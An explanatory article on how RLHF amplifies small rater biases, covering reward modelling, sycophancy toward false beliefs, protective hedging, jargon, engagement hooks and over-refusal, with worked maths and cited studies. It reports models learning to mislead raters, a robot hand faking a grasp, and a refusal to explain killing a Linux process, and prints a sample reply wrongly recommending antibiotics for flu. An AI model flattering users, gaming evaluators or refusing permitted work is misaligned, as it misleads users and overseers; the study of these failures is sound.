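# Conflicting pressures in RLHF: avoiding error, appearing competent, being agreeable and keeping the conversation going

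## How human feedback trains a chat model, and the four pressures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it to turn a language model, which predicts text, into a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions and follows instructions. People compare answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. Further training then shifts the chat model towards answers that score highly.

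RLHF has made chat models far more useful, but it trains them on human approval, which people give for several reasons. An answer can win a comparison because it is right and helps the person who asked. It can also win because the rater found no mistake in it, because it sounds expert, because it agrees with the user, or because it invites the user to keep talking. Good answers often have these last four qualities, but training may also reward them in bad answers. Sometimes two of them favor opposite answers to the same question.

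### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. When researchers at OpenAI gave the pretrained GPT-3 a piece of code and asked what a list in it was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options but no answer.

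*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT and set out the steps that later chat models follow with variations. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the contractor preferred, so four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36.

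The pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into this probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

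In the last stage the chat model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the chat model in this role the policy, written $\pi$, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of this stage in a form equivalent to:

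$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting model, which is normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the less the penalty weighs and the further training pushes towards high scores. (Ouyang and colleagues put $\beta$ in front of the penalty instead, as many papers do, so there a large $\beta$ means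 weak optimisation.)

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Accuracy affects training only through $r$, and only as far as raters noticed it and cared about it.

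### Variations on the scheme

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to do without the separate reward model. Under the objective above, the best policy takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Solving for $r$ gives the score that a policy implies for an answer, which is $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore train the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The policy still learns any bias in the pairs.

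Best-of-N selection does not change the chat model's weights. The model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert, in the chapter *Over Optimization* of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that this shifts the output away from the starting model much less than reinforcement learning does.

Developers can also replace the human rater with another model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the training of OLMo 3, an openly documented model whose DPO stage included 125,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A further stage rewarded answers that a program could verify. Automated judges are cheap, but they may not choose as people would. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories.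 One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant, and the other did not. A language model acting as judge predicted participants' clear preferences 59.6% of the time, and it picked the personalised answer considerably more often than they did. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers.

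The remaining variation uses feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. An April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to this mix. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. Unlike a preference pair, a thumb or a heart records a reaction to a single answer, usually from someone who saw no alternative.

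### What a rater's choice leaves out

Ratings carry real information about quality, but they also miss things. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should only contain information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The most obvious limit on raters is time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that employers often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models got no better at the tasks, but people judged more of their wrong answers to be correct.

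More time would not make up for a lack of knowledge. *Open Problems* cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries had unlimited time and still missed over half of the critical errors. Sometimes evaluators can't see the evidence they need. *Open Problems* also describes a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that under certain conditions, feedback from people with only a partial view is guaranteed to produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both.

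A chat rater usually has a partial view too. Most of the prompts came from users, and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors could not see what those users needed the answers for. OpenAI also told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The ratings therefore reflect the employer's priorities as well as the rater's.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what a single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tried to find out how different errors affect such a score. One group of people gave answers an overall mark from 1 to 5, while a separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall mark most, and factual errors lowered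 it much less. The checkers also agreed more closely about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). The marks seem to depend on what is easy to see, since a refusal is obvious at a glance and a false statement takes work to find.

Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't record how much better it is. *Open Problems* gives an example in which one type of answer is always worth 1 to the rater. Another is worth 10, but the rater recognises this in only 40% of cases and sees no value in the rest. The first type wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second is worth more on average. Raters who record only "better" or "worse" will push a model towards the first type.

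Raters disagree as well. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. People don't reliably agree with themselves either. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, though this is a small sample and they were rating answers to their own questions. Random disagreement of this kind largely averages out over many thousands of pairs, but the reward model will learn a bias that raters share as if it were quality.

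### One question, four answers

A user writes: "I'm fairly sure antibiotics will clear up my flu faster. Which should I ask for?" The belief is false. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics act on bacteria. A doctor may prescribe them if a bacterial infection such as pneumonia follows, but they do nothing to the flu itself. Antiviral drugs can shorten it somewhat, mainly if the patient starts them within about two days of the first symptoms. A chat model might give any of these answers:

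| Answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain correction | "None of them, I'm afraid. A virus causes flu, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. If your symptoms began in the last two days, ask a doctor or pharmacist about an antiviral such as oseltamivir." |
| Confident assent | "Good thinking, acting early makes all the difference. Ask for amoxicillin. It's the standard first choice and should have you back on your feet in a few days." |
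| Evasive hedge | "Treatment can depend on many factors, and everyone's situation is different. Some people with respiratory illnesses do receive antibiotics. A healthcare professional can advise you on what is appropriate." |
| Correction with a teaser | "Antibiotics won't help, because a virus causes flu. But there is one kind of medicine that can shorten it, and most people ask for it too late. Want to know what it is?" |

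Only the reply that agrees with the user contains a falsehood. Each sentence in the hedged reply is accurate, but the reply doesn't correct the user's mistake. The teaser corrects the mistake but withholds the one fact the user might need to act on today.

### Four pressures and the qualities they resemble

From here on, "pressure" means a tendency of the training signal to reward a trait whether or not the trait serves the user in that case. The term does not imply that the model has a motive.

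**Avoiding error** is the pressure to give answers in which nobody can find a mistake. It resembles care, and the two can use the same words. Hedging, which means qualifying or blurring a statement, is careful when it reflects the model's real uncertainty and protective when it does not. "I can't tell from here whether you have flu or something else" would be a careful remark to this user. "Treatment can depend on many factors" is protective, since there is no serious doubt that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Care also includes abstention, which means declining to answer because the model does not know. Ouyang and colleagues saw protective hedging early on. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, their model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. They suspected the cause was their own instruction to contractors to reward "epistemic humility".

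**Appearing competent** is the pressure to look expert through a firm tone, specific detail, technical vocabulary and length. Skilled answers tend to have the same features, so a rater in a hurry can reasonably use them as a guide, but only checking shows whether the skill is real. The assent names a real drug and gives a recovery time, which make it more persuasive but no more correct. Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlooked more factual errors when the wording was assertive. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, separates skill from its appearance over many answers.

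**Being agreeable** is the pressure towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or yielding to the user when the facts or the user's interests require a different response. Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the prompt conveys a false belief. Courtesy, as in "None of them, I'm afraid", changes an answer's wording but not its content. A practical test is to reverse the user's stated opinion and see whether the facts in the answer change with it. Bluntness can also be a fault. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

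**Keeping the conversation going** is the pressure to prolong the exchange or bring the user back. It typically produces engagement hooks, which invite another message or a return visit without serving the request. One example is a teaser that offers to reveal, in the next message, something the model could have said already. A question such as "When did your symptoms start?" also invites another message, but it is useful because the advice about antivirals depends on the answer.

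The pressure to keep the conversation going probably has a different source from the other three. In Ouyang and colleagues' training, each episode ended after one answer, so longer conversations were not directly rewarded, although a rater might still like a friendly offer. Training on usage data can reward continued conversation directly. Han and colleagues list whether a user continues the chat or comes back the next day among the signals that a developer could train on. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a business customer might want to maximise time spent on its platform, which its users might not want.

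A rater who knows that flu is viral will probably choose the plain correction over the other three. A rater who doesn't know this, has only a few minutes and can't see what happens later at the pharmacy could reasonably choose the response that agrees. How much harm a minority of such choices does depends on how a small lean in the ratings affects the model during training.

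## How small preferences in the ratings grow during training

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correct one 60% of the time, a model trained on their ratings with RLHF will generally agree at a different rate. That rate can be far above 60% or well below it, depending on how the model behaved beforehand and how strongly the training pushes it toward highly rated answers. Shapira and colleagues worked out this relationship for agreement with false beliefs, but their mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as protective hedging, jargon or a teaser at the end.

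### A worked example

Suppose that every answer to the user who wants antibiotics for flu either agrees or corrects, and that raters respond to nothing else. If they choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This difference is the reward gap, which is the average score of answers with a trait minus the average score of answers without it.

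Suppose also that the starting model agrees with this user 20% of the time, so that the odds of agreement are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Because the best policy weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, training multiplies these odds by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. With an optimisation strength of β = 5, the new odds are:

$$0.25 \times e^{5 \ln 1.5} \;=\; 0.25 \times 1.5^5 \;\approx\; 0.25 \times 7.6 \;\approx\; 1.9$$

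At odds of 1.9 to 1, the model agrees about 65.5% of the time. It misled one user in five at first and now misleads almost two in three, although the raters' preference was 60–40 throughout.

The result depends heavily on β and on the starting rate. With the same 60% preference, the simplified model would agree this often after training:

| Optimisation strength | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 20% | Starting rate 50% |
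|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.5% | 27% | 60% |
| β = 2 | 2.2% | 36% | 69% |
| β = 5 | 7.1% | 65.5% | 88% |
| β = 10 | 37% | 93.5% | 98% |

Only the entry for an undecided model trained at β = 1 reproduces the raters' own split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about preferences in general: RLHF can exaggerate a split even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the paper's starkest example, 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, and without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy gives that answer every time. The penalty slows this down a lot when the preference is so slight. For an undecided model to give the preferred answer 99% of the time, β would have to be about 115 with a 51% preference, but only about 11 with a 60% preference.

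A β of 5 is not extreme for published training runs. In their formatting experiments, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (*From Lists to Emojis*, 2024) weighted the penalty at 0.1 for direct preference optimisation and initially at 0.01 for reinforcement learning, which correspond to β = 10 and β = 100. But those settings describe where training would end if it reached the optimum, and their runs lasted only one or two passes through the data. Reward models also differ in the scale of their scores. The table therefore indicates the direction of the change but gives only a rough idea of its size.

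Developers watch for over-optimisation, which Lambert describes as a rise in the reward model's scores while the quality people want improves at first and then gets worse. One check splits the preference data in half and trains a reward model on each half. The policy trains against the first model, and the second serves as a test. In the run Lambert shows, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This check can catch quirks of a single reward model, but it would probably miss a 60% preference for agreement, since both halves of the data would contain it.

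### The general rule

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and two agreeing answers can get very different scores. Shapira and colleagues proved a rule that covers this case. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for an answer that lacks it. Then the change in how often the trait appears is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

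The left side is the trait's rate after training minus its rate before. The covariance on the right is positive if the starting model's answers that have the trait tend to carry larger weights $e^{\beta r}$, and the trait spreads only in that case. This can happen even if raters don't like the trait itself. If the starting model's most knowledgeable answers also contain the most jargon, rewarding knowledge will spread jargon too.

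For a trait that is either present or absent, the numerator becomes $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, where $p$ is the trait's starting rate and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 1/2 and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If the starting model almost never tells people to take antibiotics for flu, training has very little to amplify. In the example, a starting rate of 0.1% rises only to about 0.8% at β = 5.

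This protection is limited. A rise from 1% to 7% is small in percentage points, but it means seven times as many bad answers. If developers then run a second round of training on the resulting model, with the same preference in the ratings, the odds multiply again and the rate reaches 37%. The source of the starting rate also matters, because some sycophancy is present before any preference training begins.

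When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so the rule simplifies to whether the reward gap is positive, which makes the trait more common, or negative, which makes it rarer.

### Which comparisons create the gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. When both answers agree with the user, the rater's choice may teach the reward model to prefer the more polite one, but it contains no information about whether agreeing beats correcting. Shapira and colleagues call the informative comparisons mixed pairs. They proved that the reward gap equals the average log-odds with which the agreeing answer wins them:

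$$\text{reward gap} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one. The equality assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If the fit is poor, the gap can even have the opposite sign, but the result tolerates some error. For instance, if all the win rates, true and predicted, lie between 10% and 90%, a 60% preference still produces a positive gap as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

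An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how few comparisons a reward model may need to learn to prefer a trait. They removed every example containing lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which an answer formatted with a list beat the same answer without one. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting. The reward model preferred the list version 51% of the time without the added pairs, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7% of the data. For bold text, the same share of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

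These results are close to what the theory would predict, because the added pairs were practically the only mixed pairs in the data and the list won all of them, so the reward model had no evidence against lists. Doubling the added share to 1.4% took the preference only to 79.5%. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, a chat model, against several of these reward models. The chat model already used a lot of lists and bold text, and it used more of both after training, even with the reward model that had seen no added pairs.

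Covering both sides of every controversy in the training prompts does not remove a preference for agreement, because raters who favour whatever the user believes will produce a positive gap on prompts from both sides. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might do this. An agreeing answer can feel kinder, even to a rater who knows it is wrong. A rater may also share the user's mistake and choose the answer that looks right. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the gap should be largest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up data of the kind OpenAI used in 2025 is a concern, since those ratings come from the users who asked the questions.

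### When a few extreme answers decide the outcome

Because the gap is an average of log-odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers look harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth recommends something obviously dangerous and wins only 2% of the time. Overall, raters still choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are slightly below zero, so very weak optimisation would make agreement a little rarer.

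At any realistic strength this reversal disappears. Training drives the weight of the dangerous answers towards zero, so they can't hold the trait back any further, while the harmless-looking agreeing answers keep gaining. Punishing the worst examples of a trait therefore removes those examples but leaves the trait. With a starting rate of 20% and β = 5, agreement would reach about 63%, nearly as high as if the dangerous answers had never existed.

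Unusually high scores have more influence as β increases, because $e^{\beta r}$ grows so fast. Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which all agreeing answers receive the same moderate score, while most corrections score lower and a few score much higher. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, 99% of corrections score 0, and the remaining 1% score 3, perhaps because they explain the mistake so well that raters don't mind being corrected. Agreeing answers score much higher on average, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 20% to 36%. At β = 5 it falls to about 0.1%, because nearly all the policy's answers are now the high-scoring corrections.

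The reverse can also happen if the highest-scoring answers are a few unusually charming ones that agree with the user. So the average gap is a good guide to the effect of light training, but predicting the effect of heavy training requires knowing what the highest-scoring answers look like.

### Tests on real reward models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from trivia and factual benchmarks and added hints from the user. In one example, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guessed "Yes". In other conversations, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. A chat model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three openly available reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

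On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. But on the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward models favoured the correction, so training should make a model less sycophantic there.

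The figure is somewhat noisy. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth, firmness or length as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for this. Some prompts also contained no real mistake, such as one in which the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They separated the prompts on which agreement scored higher from those on which correction did, then applied best-of-N selection to a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

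Some of this agreement is automatic, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning answers. The test does show that a gap measured on answers a different chat model was instructed to write carries over to answers a model writes without such instructions. It doesn't cover the earlier step, from human ratings to the reward model's scores.

Best-of-N selection makes small gaps matter more because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the simplified flu example, any agreeing answer outscores any correction, so the user sees agreement whenever at least one of the N candidates agrees. With a starting rate of 20%, that happens 67% of the time for N = 5 and 97% of the time for N = 16. These percentages would be the same if the gap were a hundredth of a point. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, which weakens the effect.

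### Where reward models depart from the raters

The theory so far assumes that the reward model accurately reflects what raters prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately real reward models do this for five traits: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

The comparison required pairs of answers that differed in one trait and as little else as possible. GPT-4o first answered a question, then rewrote the answer to strengthen the trait. In the paper's example for jargon, a remark about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting changes an answer in other ways too, so comparing this version with the original would be unfair. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the altered answer to remove the trait, and the two rewritten versions were compared. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait,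 and the majority view counted as the human preference.

Four reward models scored the same pairs. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version of pair $i$ with more of the trait, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ record the human majority's choice in the same way. The two measures are:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i-h_i|$$

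Skew is how often the model chooses the version with more of the trait. Miscalibration is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority. This differs from the calibration of a chat model's stated confidence.

Reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Individual human votes went against the majority less often, between 14% and 28% of the time depending on the trait. Reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 21% for people. On vagueness and jargon, reward models conflicted with the human majority on more than half of pairs, about as often as random choice would.

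The correlations show the same pattern. On average, human judges mildly disliked responses with more of a given trait (a correlation of −0.12 between having more of the trait and being preferred), while reward models moderately favored them (+0.36).

The training data offer a likely explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Human judges who saw jargon in isolation favored it much less, though this may be partly because they were a different group of people. In ordinary data, technical vocabulary often comes with a knowledgeable answer, so a reward model trained only on which answer won can easily learn to favor the vocabulary itself. Lists had an even larger advantage in the training data, at 65.5%, and reward models chose the more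 structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked the structure too, so there was little conflict between their preferences and the models'.

Sycophancy, by contrast, is attributed by Shapira and colleagues to people's preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found some support for this. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and reward models slightly less often, but their choices conflicted on about 41% of pairs. The rewritten answers were mild because GPT-4o was told not to overdo the sycophancy, and most of the questions concerned opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy. The results are therefore a poor guide to how people respond when a model endorses a factual mistake.

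When used as judges, the chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, much more often than people did. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 usually favored length, bold text, lists and an affirmative tone more strongly than people did. Replacing human raters with these models could therefore have made the problem worse.

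The samples are small. After the researchers removed ties and split votes, 85 to 98 pairs per trait remained, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The differences for length and jargon are larger than that margin, but the difference for sycophancy is not. For vagueness, the researchers themselves were the three judges. Retraining the reward models on deliberately altered pairs reduced the average conflict to 32.5%, which suggests that the training data had caused part of it.

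### One score for raters with different criteria

In the flu example, the 60% could come from raters who are each unsure and lean slightly towards agreement. It could equally come from a divided group in which 60% share the user's mistake and always choose agreement, while 40% know better and always choose the correction. The pooled win rate would be the same in both cases, so the reward model would learn the same gap of ln 1.5.

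Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as what the rater knows, who they are or which instruction they were following. Hidden context does not harm the ranking if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but it can distort the ranking when it affects some answers much more than others. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

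More data would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average value to people from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's pooled choices. They bound the possible loss using the ratio of the best possible policy's average value to that of the policy RLHF produces. This ratio depends on how sharply raters distinguish between answers, measured by $s$, the log-odds that a rater picks the better of two answers at opposite ends of that rater's scale. For large $s$, the worst-case ratio can reach at least about $s$ if training doesn't limit drift from the starting model, and can grow exponentially in $s$ if it does. The worst case assumes the least favourable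 mix of users, so a typical mix should do better.

In an experiment on real ratings, a reward model merged two criteria into one score. The ratings came from a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained for helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52% of these prompts. The one trained for harmlessness did so on only 4%, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The combined model, which had no information about which criterion should apply to a given prompt, preferred the harmful answer on 25%.

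Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on raters with differing preferences scores answers in the same order as their Borda count. In an election, a Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a chat model, it amounts to how often an answer would beat another answer drawn at random from the pool, averaged over all raters. An answer's rank therefore depends on which other answers are in the pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda count result to direct preference optimisation.

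The divided raters in the flu example show what this can lead to. Suppose that everyone dislikes the answer they believe to be false more than anything else, and that both groups put an evasive hedge second. The table shows how often each answer would beat a random rival, first with three answers in the pool and then with a flat refusal added:

| Answer | Raters who share the mistake (60%) | Raters who know better (40%) | Win rate without refusals | Win rate with refusals |
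|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | First choice | Last choice | 60% | 60% |
| Evasive hedge | Second choice | Second choice | 50% | 67% |
| Refusal | Below the hedge | Below the hedge | – | 33% |
| Correction | Last choice | First choice | 40% | 40% |

Agreement gets the highest score when the pool contains no refusals. Adding refusals gives the hedge the highest score, even though no rater ranks it first and no rater's preferences have changed. Strong optimisation would then make the hedge the model's usual reply.

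## Avoiding error: hedging, vagueness and refusal

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that preference data might favour vague answers because broad statements are harder to prove false and raters may therefore penalise them less. For example, a rater can look up the figure in "Oseltamivir shortens flu by about a day", but "Some treatments may help some people recover sooner" contains nothing specific to check. A chat model trained on such ratings can avoid penalties by qualifying a claim, making it more general, adding a disclaimer, referring the user to a professional or refusing to answer.

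All of these moves have a cost, because a rater who wanted an answer may notice that it is missing. Suppose a specific claim is right with probability $p$, a rater notices an error with probability $d$, and a noticed error lowers the score by $L$. Suppose also that hedging avoids this loss but makes the answer less useful, which lowers the score by $h$. Hedging then raises the average score when:

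$$(1-p)\,d\,L \;>\; h$$

If, for illustration, $L$ is 4 and $h$ is 0.5, a model that is right 80% of the time gains from hedging only if raters catch more than 62.5% of its errors. At 95% accuracy it never gains, because its average penalty for errors would be only 0.2 even if raters caught all of them, which is less than $h$.

A reward like this would make the model cautious in a fairly sensible way, mostly on questions it often gets wrong. Protective hedging requires a further cause. Raters may like hedging for its own sake, which makes $h$ negative, or training may turn hedging into a general habit that spreads to questions the model could answer. The cannonball reply from InstructGPT looks like a result of raters' preferences, since OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility.

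### Telling careful hedging from protective hedging

Suppose the user with flu asks whether an antiviral would still help on the fourth day. "Possibly, but the evidence is weaker after the second day" is calibrated uncertainty, because the evidence really is weaker. If the user asks whether the nearest pharmacy has oseltamivir in stock, "I don't know" is justified abstention. "Treatment can depend on many factors" is protective as a reply to either question.

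One way to check a qualification is to change what the model knows and see whether the qualification changes. If the user adds that a laboratory test has confirmed influenza, a model that said "I can't tell whether you have flu" should stop saying so. The sentence about many factors would fit equally well before and after the test result, or in an answer about back pain.

A response can also hedge heavily and still accept a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, credited one of them to "some experts", and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The hedging made the reply sound more careful than it was, because the model never questioned whether eating socks is important. The researchers attributed this mistake to a shortage of training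 prompts with false premises.

*PhantomBench* (2026) applies something like the knowledge test on a large scale by asking models about concepts that do not exist. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 made things up 7.3% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so some of their success came from a general reluctance to answer. Across the main models, the rate of made-up answers was 33.4% when they were asked what a concept meant and 16.2% when they were asked whether it existed. The models evidently had some relevant knowledge that they did not use when asked for a meaning.

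A model that refuses every question makes no errors, so a low error rate alone cannot show good judgement. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, therefore report both coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. They left the model Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised coverage on the trivia questions of TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. But what it had learned about the model's reliability did not transfer well, even to another set of short factual questions, where it scored worse than a system that always says "I don't know" under a rule that penalises errors.

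### Evasive answers, stock disclaimers and the Linux process

Evasiveness was an early side effect of training models to be harmless. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. It designed its next training method to produce a model that would explain its objections instead. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists other habits of early chat models, including stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", uninformative hedging and constant apologies.

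In a widely mocked failure from 2023, a user asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The model declined to explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert notes that stories like this faded quickly.

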